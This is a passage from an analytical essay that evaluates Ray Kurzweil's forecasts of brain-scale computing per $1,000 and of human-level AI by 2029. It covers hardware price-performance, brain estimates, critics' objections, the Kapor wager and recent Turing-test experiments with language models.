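| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 48-fold |
| 8-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 24-fold |
| 4-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 12-fold |
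| 4-bit, skipping half the multiplications | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6-fold |

The last row depends on "sparsity". If the programmer sets half of a network's connection strengths to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the calculations that use them, and Nvidia counts those calculations as though the chip had done them.

Kurzweil never defined "calculation", so it is unclear from his texts which row to use. The short formats are a reasonable choice because his figures for 2000 onwards already assumed the simple calculations of a neural network. If a synapse has only about 26 distinguishable strengths, as Bartol and colleagues estimated, a program imitating it may not need seven decimal digits of precision.

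Kurzweil drew his curve from machines that calculated in longer formats. Moving from 32 bits to 8 or 4 raises the curve partly because each calculation handles fewer bits, and designers can shorten the format only a few more times before they run out of bits. Even with these shorter formats, $1,000 buys fewer than 10^16 calculations per second in every case in the table.

### Renting

The forecast looks better if the $1,000 is spent on renting, because it can then cover a fast machine for a short time. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic without the sparsity allowance, so five of them reach 10^16. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a typical rental price in recent years, five chips cost $12.50 an hour, and $1,000 rents them for 80 hours. In 16-bit arithmetic, reaching 10^16 takes ten chips, which $1,000 rents for 40 hours.

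So anyone with $1,000 can have 10^16 operations per second for a few days. Kurzweil was measuring the speed of a machine that $1,000 buys outright and that its owner can run for years. That sum pays for half of an RTX 5090. Over four years of continuous use, that half would do about 18 times as much 8-bit computing as the rented chips do in their 80 hours, though the owner would also pay for electricity. If the question is whether a person of ordinary means can try out a brain-sized program, renting does matter, and the forecast came closer than the purchase figures suggest.

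### Kurzweil's own later record

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when his 2005 book came out. He presents this as evidence that the world is still on schedule for the Singularity. But his formula implies growth of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, twenty times as much. Measured by growth since 2005, hardware in 2023 had reached the level the formula gives for 2019.

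Kurzweil's formula missed the level of computing power per dollar by more than it missed the growth. The leading machine for 2023 in his data is Google's TPU v5e, an AI processor that delivers about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 cps for $1,000. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 cps for 2023, the year it reaches 10^16, which is about eighty times as much. It put the TPU's level in 2017. Slower growth than forecast explains a factor of twenty in the shortfall, and the remaining factor of four arises because the formula already overstated what $1,000 bought in 2005.

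Even that result depends on some generous assumptions. The 130 billion are evidently 8-bit operations, and Google rents the chip out instead of selling it, so any purchase price is an estimate based on the rent. The LessWrong post puts the price at $4,730, which gives 83 billion operations per second per dollar. Kurzweil's 130 billion implies a price of around $3,000 at the same speed.

The change of number format also inflates the 11,200-fold gain. On the RTX 5090, 8-bit arithmetic is eight times as fast as 32-bit. If Kurzweil's comparison includes a similar factor, computing in the same format became about 1,400 times cheaper, and the doubling time was closer to 21 months than to the 16 he gives.

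A doubling time of sixteen months is slower than the eleven months his formula gives for 2023, so it is a concession, though he does not present it as one. In the 2024 book he also describes his chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. That description no longer includes the upward bend that had brought the date forward from about 2046 to 2023.

Kurzweil has not fully adopted the slower rate. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, he said the price of information technology falls by 50 percent a year, which means that a dollar buys twice as much each year. At the slower rate, with a doubling every sixteen months, the price falls by about 40 percent a year.

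In the same talk he claimed a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939, with an Nvidia chip as the latest point. He credits the chip with about half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, nearly four times the figure for the Google chip about a year earlier. Dividing the 20 petaFLOP/s that Nvidia advertised for its B200 chip by a price of $40,000 also gives half a trillion, but the 20 petaFLOP/s assume 4-bit numbers and sparsity. If Kurzweil calculated it this way, the gain over the Google chip disappears on a like-for-like basis. In 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the B200 performs about 5 petaFLOP/s, or 125 billion per dollar, slightly less than he credits to the Google chip.

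### Why the curve flattened, and when 10^16 might come

Researchers who hold the number format fixed find slower growth than Kurzweil does. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 for Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in computing. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time was a little over two years for the processors that AI researchers commonly used and almost three years for the best performers at any given time. Epoch has since estimated that AI chips' speed per dollar at a given format grows around 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years.

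Kurzweil's record rose faster because it combines this steady improvement with two large steps. Programmers moved heavy computing from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and then from long number formats to short ones. Each step was a gain for anyone whose program could use it, but the switch to graphics chips can be made only once.

Meanwhile, gains in switching speed, one of the old sources of progress, had nearly stopped. The fastest personal-computer processors ran at just under 4 billion cycles per second in 2005 and run at about 6 billion now.

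The new paradigm that Kurzweil expected to take over around 2019 has not arrived. No company sells computers made of carbon nanotubes or other self-organizing molecular circuits, and all the recent figures come from silicon chips. Kurzweil said on the *About The Author* page that such circuits were already working experimentally, and he counted the vertical stacking of ordinary chips as a first step towards them. Stacking has become important, especially in memory, but it has not restored the growth in speed per dollar that his formula required.

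The date for 10^16 now depends on the format and on which growth rate continues. These projections start from the RTX 5090's launch price in 2026:

| Arithmetic | Doubling every 16 months (Kurzweil, 2024) | Doubling every 2.6 years (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2032 | 2038 |
| 32-bit | 2036 | 2046 |

Epoch's rate suits a forecast that keeps the format fixed better than Kurzweil's sixteen months, which include the gains from changing the format. The dates in the right-hand column are therefore more plausible, although cheaper chips than this one, or a new design for brain-like programs, could bring them forward.

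### Memory

Kurzweil's functional estimate of the brain's memory is 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much working memory in 2018, which would require a price of 80 cents a gigabyte. Ordinary memory modules sold for roughly $7 to $12 a gigabyte that year, so $1,000 bought around 100 gigabytes. After allowing for inflation, that is about a tenth of what he expected.

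Prices then fell, and for a while the forecast looked merely late. During a glut in 2023, older types of memory dropped below $2 a gigabyte, so 1.25 terabytes cost a little over $2,000, or perhaps $1,400 in 2005 dollars. But from late 2025, demand from AI data centres caused a shortage, and by early 2026 newer modules cost around $10 a gigabyte again. At that price 1.25 terabytes cost about $12,500, so the forecast was further from coming true than in 2023. A smooth exponential curve does not include such reversals, though one shortage does not show that the long decline in memory prices is over.

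Permanent storage met the target easily. In 2018 a solid-state drive of that size cost a few hundred dollars. But a drive is far slower than working memory, so a program that had to read most of its stored knowledge many times a second could not run from one.

### The smaller brain of 2012 and 2024

Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's speed from 10^16 calculations per second in 2005 to about 10^14 in 2012. He based the later figure on 300 million pattern recognizers in the neocortex, allowing 3,000 calculations per cycle for each. He thought even this erred on the high side, because most simulations of a recognizer used only a fraction of that number.

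He presented the result as a confirmation. On the *About The Author* page, he wrote that in 2005 he had derived a figure of approximately 10^14 and had used a range up to 10^16 to be conservative. That account omits his 2005 estimate of 10^15, which was based on the cerebellum. The new calculation also excludes the cerebellum, since it covers only the neocortex. The exclusion matters little if the aim is a machine that reasons and talks, but more if the machine has to control a body.

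He reduced the memory estimate at the same time, by a factor of about sixty. Each recognizer in his model has on average eight connections upwards and eight downwards:

1. Identifying one recognizer out of 300 million takes about 30 bits, or roughly 4 bytes, so eight inputs need 32 bytes.
2. A one-byte weight for each input adds 8 bytes, which makes 40.
3. The eight downward connections need another 32 bytes, for a total of 72.
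4. Multiplying 72 bytes by 300 million recognizers gives about 20 billion bytes, or 20 gigabytes.

In 2005 he had allowed a million bits for each of ten million chunks of knowledge. Now he allowed 576 bits for each of 300 million units. Each unit needs fewer bits because the recognizers share links. A recognizer for the letter "p" does not need its own list of every word that contains one, because all the "p" recognizers use the same set of links. The model has about 5 billion links, whereas the same chapter estimates that the brain has a quadrillion connections. So few links can hold what a person knows only if his theory of the neocortex is right, and no working program had tested it at that scale. If it is right, memory was not an obstacle by 2012, when the 20 gigabytes the model needs cost about $100.

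In the 2024 book, Kurzweil again puts the brain at about 10^14 operations per second, this time based on how often neurons fire. He describes the old 10^16 as an upper bound, calculated from 10^11 neurons with 10^3 synapses each, firing on the order of 100 times a second. He writes that neurons fire about once a second on average, and that an estimate based on the brain's energy use puts the rate as low as 0.29 times a second. That could bring the total down to 10^13. He adds that Moravec reached a similar figure by a different method, and that human thought probably does not require every neuron.

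### Does the smaller figure rescue the forecast?

If the brain performs 10^14 cps, the hardware arrived roughly when Kurzweil said it would. The Google chip of 2023 provides 1.3 × 10^14 cps for $1,000, and 2023 is the exact year he had derived from his formula. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card launched at $999, had already reached 10^14 cps in 2018. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 still buys slightly less than that, about 8 × 10^13 cps with the better cards.

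This agreement comes from two errors of similar size. Kurzweil overestimated the hardware of 2023 about eightyfold, then cut his estimate for the brain a hundredfold. The lower estimate does not make his hardware forecast more accurate, because his 2005 formula put 10^14 cps at $1,000 in about 2017. Measured against that date, the hardware was between one and six years late if low-precision operations count, and in 32-bit arithmetic it has still not reached 10^14 cps at that price.

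Kurzweil made one forecast for the smaller figure, 10^14 cps. In a 2012 interview, he said he expected personal computers to reach it routinely "well before the end of this decade", starting from desktop machines at 10^10 cps and allowing for special chips. A few expensive gaming computers reached that speed in late 2018 using 16-bit numbers, but ordinary computers did not. *A conversation on creating a mind* (Kurzweil, 2022) republished the interview under a new date with the sentence unchanged, so readers who did not know its origin would think the prediction had ten more years to come true.

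Kurzweil first argued for the lower figure in 2012, eight years before the earliest of his dates, so he did not invent it to excuse a missed deadline. In *How to Create a Mind*, he still expected 10^16 cps to cost $1,000 by the early 2020s. At that point, he based the lower figure on a model of the neocortex and did not use hardware prices.

The 2024 version is harder to judge independently of the hardware record. Its evidence on firing rates is sound and has nothing to do with computers, but much of it was old. Lennie's energy calculations date from 2003, two years before Kurzweil's original estimate. Kurzweil also corrected only the firing rate, which lowered his total, whereas Carlsmith combined similarly low rates with more synapses and more computation per signal. An estimate of 10^14 is within Carlsmith's range, but he thought 10^15 was the figure that would probably be enough. At 2026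 launch prices, $1,000 did not buy 10^15 without 4-bit numbers and the allowance for sparsity.

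## Why would brain-scale hardware bring human-level AI by 2029?

Kurzweil argues that human-level AI will need the right software as well as brain-scale hardware. He says scientists are learning how the brain works at an exponential rate, so they will know enough to write a program with human-level intelligence about a decade after the hardware becomes cheap. Critics have disputed both his view of how complicated the brain is and his belief that understanding grows as steadily as computing power. The most serious weakness is that he never measures understanding, so the date 2029 rests on his judgement about brain research and does not follow from the figure of 10^16 calculations per second.

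### From brain scans to software

AI Impacts pieced the software argument together from separate passages of the 2005 book. With Kurzweil's dates added, it runs as follows.

1. Instruments for observing the brain improve exponentially. Kurzweil writes that their resolution doubles every year, both in space (the smallest detail they show) and in time (the briefest event they catch).
2. The results accumulate at a similar pace, with databases of brain scans and models doubling in size about once a year.
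3. Models follow closely behind the data, because researchers quickly turn new findings about a brain region into a working simulation of it.
4. By the mid-2020s, researchers therefore have effective models of human intelligence.
5. Engineers build programs on the same principles, and by 2029 one of them passes the Turing test.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps by about 2020, about nine years before he expected the software. The price matters little, since a laboratory could test a brain-sized program on a machine that costs millions. Supercomputers reached 10^16 cps in 2011, so if his estimate of the brain is right, researchers have lacked only the program since then.

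Kurzweil wants researchers to learn how each type of neuron behaves and how groups of neurons connect, and then to use the methods they discover in AI. He does not propose to copy a brain into a computer cell by cell and switch it on. At a 2009 conference on the Singularity, he said that the engineering work of emulating a brain would allow people to understand intelligence. A report of the conference in The New Atlantis objected that he and his followers had never outlined how this would happen.

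The first two steps concern instruments and stored data, which researchers can measure. The argument depends mostly on the third step, from data to working models. Here Kurzweil could cite the models of hearing and of the cerebellum that he had used to estimate the brain's speed. In a passage of the 2005 book reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he claims that researchers already had effective models of several dozen brain regions, and that a region's function is often simpler than its neurons.

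The worm *C. elegans* is a counterexample, because researchers had still not fully simulated its behaviour more than thirty years after mapping its neural connections. Kurzweil's defenders can answer that the map left out how strongly each connection acts. If so, researchers cannot tell in advance which data they need, and the yearly doubling of a database is a poor guide to when a model will work.

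### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil also argues that there is less to understand than people think. If the brain's design is simple enough, researchers could finish the job by the 2020s even if they had barely started in 2005. His evidence is the size of the human genome, the DNA from which every brain develops. The best-known version dates from 2010, and the biologist P. Z. Myers quotes it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*:

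1. The genome has three billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. There are four kinds of letter, so each takes two bits to record, which makes six billion bits. Kurzweil gives this as about 800 million bytes (the exact figure is 750 million).
2. Much of the genome is repetitive. Lossless compression, which shortens repeated passages without discarding anything, reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
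3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. A program of that size has about a million lines of code.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who builds computer models of the brain, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

Kurzweil has given several figures for the compressed genome. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he put it at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word, and mentioned one sequence that repeats hundreds of thousands of times. The 2005 book gives 30 to 100 million bytes. The differences hardly affect his conclusion, because he was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code.

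A brain with 100 trillion connections plainly contains more than 25 million bytes. In 2006, Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, described the brain's design as a billion times simpler than the brain itself. He accounts for the difference in three ways:

- **Repetition.** The cerebellum contains a module of four types of neurons, repeated about ten billion times. The cortex has a more complicated module for recognizing patterns, which he thought in 2010 was repeated about a billion times.
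- **Self-organization.** The genome specifies processes that start from partly random wiring and then bring it into order.
- **Learning.** A person's experience adds a great deal of information after the design has done its work.

People must learn most of what they know. The 25 million bytes that Kurzweil estimates for the brain's genetic design information are 2 × 10^8 bits, one fifty-thousandth of the 10^13 bits he estimates for its functional memory. He does not see this as a problem, because an AI system can also learn from experience. Large language models support him on this point, since the programs that train them are short and almost everything the models can do comes from data.

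### Is the genome a specification of the brain?

Myers, who taught at the University of Minnesota, Morris, thought the argument failed at its first step because the genome does not contain the brain's design. The genome holds molecular tools and rules for when cells use them. A brain develops through interactions among a few hundred billion cells, each responding to its neighbours and its surroundings. Myers called the genome the data and the organism's development the program.

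He illustrated this with RHEB, a protein active in the brain and built from 184 amino acids. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes of code, but a programmer could not work out from those bytes what RHEB does. Biologists learned that it helps control how cells multiply by changing the activity of one protein and measuring the effect on others. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. DeepMind's AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of many proteins from their sequences that year, but a protein's shape is only part of such a description.

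Kurzweil replied within days that he had forecast two decades for reverse engineering the brain, and that press reports had wrongly given one. He also said he had never proposed to work out the brain by reading the genome. Researchers would do that by studying the brain, and he cited the genome only to show that the brain's design could not be as complex as some theorists thought. He called this an argument from information theory, the mathematics of how much data a message contains, and said that Myers did not understand it. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) concluded that the two men agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity.

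Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, if later events keep adding information. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor would not show how little information it takes to create the operating systems and games that run on it. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each pyramidal neuron is also unique, in ways that matter to how the brain works and that the genome does not specify.

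Kurzweil's limit on program length, which he takes from the genome, holds only for a program that simulates the brain's development. A genome produces a brain only inside living tissue, where chemistry carries out its instructions. A computer program as short as the genome would have to simulate that chemistry, including the folding of proteins and the growth of cells. It might be short, because the laws of physics take little space to write down, but running it would take vastly more than 10^16 cps. Kurzweil's forecast depends on a program that does what a grown brain does without simulating its development, and the genome sets no limit on the length of that program. Repetition in the cortex gives some reason to hope that it would also be short, but this is a separate and less certain argument.

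Even if we knew that the program was short, we wouldn't know how long it would take to find. There are far too many possible million-line programs to search through, and almost none of them do anything useful. Short rules can also be very hard to understand. The mathematician Lothar Collatz is credited with asking in 1937 what happens if someone starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly applies one rule, halving the number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. More than eighty years later, mathematicians still had not determined whether every starting number eventually leads to 1.

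### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had funded a large brain-mapping institute. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, he and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted the need for faster hardware but disputed the forecast for software (Allen and Greaves, 2011). They argued that nobody can write software with human-level intelligence without first understanding human cognition in depth, and that science had only begun to develop that understanding. Meeting Kurzweil's timetable, they argued, would therefore take a massive acceleration in brain research.

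They expected the opposite, because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they typically need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance takes more work than the last. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Progress is also irregular. Long periods of laboratory work lead to a few insights at times nobody can predict, and scientists sometimes have to reconsider what they thought was settled because of a new theory.

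They thought better scanning would not release the brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with flight, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate how the bird flies without knowing how the parts work together. They were equally doubtful about building intelligence without copying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought AI research was far from that goal, was not improving exponentially and faced the same brake.

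Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine on 19 October. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a 2011 blog post, reprints long extracts from both sides, including Kurzweil's main replies.

- **Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law.** Kurzweil answered that many scientific laws describe the combined result of unpredictable events. Nobody can say where one molecule of a gas will go, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. In the same way, individual technology projects are unpredictable while the overall trend in price-performance is regular.
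- **They had warned that such laws "work until they don't".** Kurzweil answered with his argument about paradigms: a single method, such as shrinking vacuum tubes, runs out, but the wider trend continues.
- **He took them to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique.** That was impossible, he replied, because the design would then require hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome. Chemical controls on the genes add little to the total.
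- **They had assumed that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up.** He answered that he was looking for biologically inspired methods to speed up AI, which had progressed largely without insight into how the brain does similar work.

His first two replies support the trend in hardware much better than the trend in understanding. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules, whose individual motions average out. The price of computing likewise reflects the work of many engineers and companies. But understanding intelligence may depend on a handful of discoveries, and one that comes twenty years late would delay everything that relies on it.

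Kurzweil's reply about the genome does address the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves expect each level of the brain to reveal another beneath it, and Kurzweil answers that the levels must run out, because the brain's design fits into tens of millions of bytes. If he is right, the complexity has a limit, but it could still slow research for a century, because the size of the design doesn't establish how hard it is to work out.

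Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, thought neuroscientists were discovering the brain's complexity faster than engineers were improving computers (*Why we needn't fear the “singularity”*, 2015). Chipmakers could nearly fit as many transistors on a piece of silicon as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists had learned that one neuron does far more than one transistor. Loeb compared this to engineers advancing from propeller planes to rockets while astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought. He still expected networks of very simple artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete. His objection applies more to forecasts that need a faithful copy of the brain than to forecasts of a machine that only has to match what people can do.

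Later brain mapping gives each side some support. The Allen Institute reports a complete cellular map of the adult mouse brain, with more than 5,300 cell types, and has joined projects to map the connections in mouse and macaque brains. Instruments have improved greatly, as Kurzweil expected. The thousands of cell types are the kind of variety Allen and Greaves had in mind. But a mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons, so each type has thousands of members on average, which fits Kurzweil's claim about repetition. A catalogue of cells does not show how quickly researchers are learning what the circuits compute.

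### Aaronson and the problem of dating a discovery

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had more sympathy for Kurzweil than Myers did. In Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he accepted that the Singularity was compatible with the known laws of physics and said he would welcome an end to disease and death. But he doubted that it would come before 2045, or even before 2300. He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject:

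1. Scientists cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first. In his own field, researchers can often state a problem with perfect clarity, know exactly what would count as a solution and still have no idea how to find one. That experience had taught him to avoid estimating how long a solution would take.
2. The more distant a goal is, the likelier it becomes that people will discover on the way why it was the wrong goal. Uploading brains to computers might come to look like a prejudice of the early twenty-first century.
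3. Other people were already saying what was worth saying about the Singularity, so he could contribute more elsewhere.
4. The Doomsday Argument, a piece of probabilistic reasoning, suggests that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first of all the humans who will ever live. Aaronson did not fully accept it, but he took it as a check on hopes for billions of glorious years to come.
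5. He had worked on AI as a student, including on a team of football-playing robots. He found a field with exciting progress and a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

Only Aaronson's points about unanswered questions and about his experience of AI bear directly on the 2029 date, and they conflict. If nobody can tell how far off a solution is, Aaronson had no better basis for "centuries or millennia" than Kurzweil had for two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this objection in the comments on the post. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. Developments in AI since 2008 have made Aaronson's guess look far too long, but they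 do not weaken his warning about estimating the time to a discovery.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had given the same warning in *THE REALITY CLUB* (2002), a set of replies to Kurzweil. He agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionize society, but he objected to putting a date on it because it required fundamental new ideas. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, although he doubted it would take as long as 500.

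### What would connect 10^16 to 2029?

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop quickly, but does not express its progress in years or compare it with the progress of hardware. Even a reader who accepts his brain estimate, his hardware curve and his claims about scanning therefore cannot calculate when the software will be ready.

Kurzweil's brain estimate gives only the earliest date for human-level AI, since a program cannot run before there is a machine fast enough for it. By his formula, $1,000 would buy about 1.2 × 10^18 cps in 2029, more than a hundred times his estimate for the brain. That estimate could therefore have been a hundred times too low without delaying the forecast, provided the hardware kept to his curve. An estimate of 10^14 cps would not have made the forecast date earlier, because researchers would still have had to learn how to write the program.

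Kurzweil based his hardware forecast on a starting level, a target and a doubling time. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no equivalent measures of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. The table shows why all three matter. It assumes, for illustration, that understanding can be measured as a percentage and that it grew exponentially from 2005.

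| Share of the necessary understanding in 2005 | Complete if it doubles every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2012 | 2018 | 2038 |
| 0.01 percent | 2018 | 2032 | 2071 |
| 0.0001 percent | 2025 | 2045 | 2105 |

Kurzweil's expectation of effective models by the mid-2020s matches one cell of this table, but he gives no reason to choose that cell over the others. There is also no evidence that understanding grows exponentially. If the complexity brake is real, the doubling time would lengthen as research advanced, and every date in the table would move later.

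The same gap weakens the case against Kurzweil. AI Impacts noted that Allen and Greaves call progress slow and the remaining distance great, but that neither claim shows the work will take until after 2045. Both sides need comparable measurements of progress, and neuroscientists could collect several kinds.

- **A score for understanding.** Researchers could test how well a model of a brain region predicts the region's responses to new inputs, and compare this with how well repeated recordings predict one another. Neuroscientists have already made this comparison for cells in the retina. The share of the brain for which models come close to that ceiling would be a rough measure of how much researchers understand.
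- **A record over time.** Scores for the same regions over several decades would show whether progress is exponential and, if so, how long it takes to double. Kurzweil had a century of data on computers and nothing similar for models of the brain.
- **The delay between data and models.** For each region or animal, historians of science could compare the date of an adequate map with the date of a working simulation. A delay that shrank from case to case would support Kurzweil's claim that models follow closely behind data.
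- **The effort each region takes.** If each new region required more researchers and more years than the last, even with better instruments, Allen and Greaves would be right about the brake.
- **A link to intelligence.** Kurzweil's examples come from sight, hearing and movement. Researchers would also have to show that models of regions involved in language and reasoning improve what an AI system can do.

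Such measurements would test only the route Kurzweil described, in which the software comes from brain research. A machine could also pass the Turing test using methods that draw little on brain scans, and Kurzweil conceded in 2011 that AI had mostly developed that way.

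## How does the 2029 forecast look in late 2026?

Language models already pass short Turing tests, so Kurzweil's date looks far more plausible than it did when he chose it. But the test he agreed to in 2002 gives each judge two hours with each candidate, and experimenters have so far used much shorter conversations or a handful of questions. Kurzweil has also begun to describe the 2029 milestone more broadly, which makes it harder to check. Developers built the models that pass with little help from the brain research he expected to produce them.

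### The wager with Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, is betting that none will. If he wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he helped found. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

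Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it, and those two members choose the third.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
3. Each judge questions all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. A session has at least three trials.
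4. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. He can call for a session earlier, but he has to find the money for it.

The ranking condition makes the test harder than it looks. If a computer were so good that the judges could only guess, it would be as likely as any foil to rank near the top, and would meet the condition in somewhat more than half of all trials, so even a perfect imitation could fail a trial by chance. The published rules leave open how many of the three trials the computer has to pass, and the committee could face an awkward decision if it passes only one or two.

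Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. He thought it would fail because it lacks human experiences and emotions. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil countered that reverse engineering the brain would produce programs able to think like a human.

Kurzweil has also said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil tried the program himself, found it lacking and published the transcript.

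### How Kurzweil describes the milestone now

Kurzweil still forecasts 2029, but he now expects AI to achieve more by then. In a June 2024 interview with the Guardian, he defined human-level intelligence as matching the most skilled people in a particular field, and said AI would do so "in most respects" by 2029. He said some skills, such as writing an Oscar-winning screenplay, might take a few more years. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do everything any human can do, but better, to arrive at the same time.

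Kurzweil repeated the 2029 forecast in 2026. In March, a profile by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), reported that he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and described AGI as a computer able to do any human job. In April he told the HumanX conference in San Francisco that the definition of AGI might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029, according to 이's *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (2026). In September he stood by a date of around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

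The versions of the forecast could easily come true in different years. A machine could win the wager using only text, but to do "any human job" it would also need to do physical work such as nursing and plumbing. Kurzweil concedes that the definition is vague, so he and his critics could disagree in 2030 about whether he was right. The wager is the better test of his forecast because he and an opponent agreed on its terms in advance.

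Kurzweil is writing a book about the arrival of AGI, due in 2029. At HumanX, he said that he had asked Google's Gemini model what the book would contain, and that it produced ideas he had not yet published. He took this as evidence of creativity, but he has been publishing books and essays on the subject since 1990, so a model trained on them would have had plenty of material to draw on.

### Language models in the Turing test

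The best-known experiments are by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In 2024 they reported a test in which people chatted with one partner at a time and took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. They released the first results of a stricter version in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games.

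Jones and Bergen tested three language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. They told some only to convince the judge that they were human, and others to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
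|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine should score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 scored considerably higher because the judges had mistaken ideas about how people and machines write, and the character it played fit their idea of a person. Without the character, judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 almost two times in three.

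The judges were not very demanding, either. They made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested the candidates' knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They mistook ELIZA, a very simple program, for the human nearly a quarter of the time. The student judges did better than the online recruits, and Llama did not beat the real person when students were judging, even when it played the character.

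Five minutes might be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. It had 205 participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Models still passed as human, according to UC San Diego, where Bergen works. This is the best evidence so far that the first result did not depend on judges having too little time, though 15 minutes split between two candidates is far less than the wager's two hours with each.

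### Harder tests

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) found in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that judges do much better under different conditions. They gave the same model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, a participant chatted with the machine for two minutes and then guessed whether it was human. In the harder test, the participant talked to a person and the machine side by side for five minutes. The researchers also checked that participants had understood the instructions, and paid both people a bonus if the judge got the answer right.

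When the model was told to behave like a person, with typos and changes of mind, judges were right 44 percent of the time in the easy test and 71 percent in the harder one. Without those instructions, the figures were 68 and 93 percent. Each figure comes from only 29 to 41 games. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so it is unclear whether the extra time, the direct comparison or the money helped most. They also used a very small model, with about one four-hundredth as many adjustable connections as the Llama model that Jones and Bergen tested. The experiment is good evidence that the rules matter, but little evidence of how the best systems would do.

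Rahimov and colleagues cite a result from Temtsin and colleagues (2025), in which judges who could talk for as long as they liked identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 percent of the time. That model dates from 2023, and newer models have since passed tests that older ones failed.

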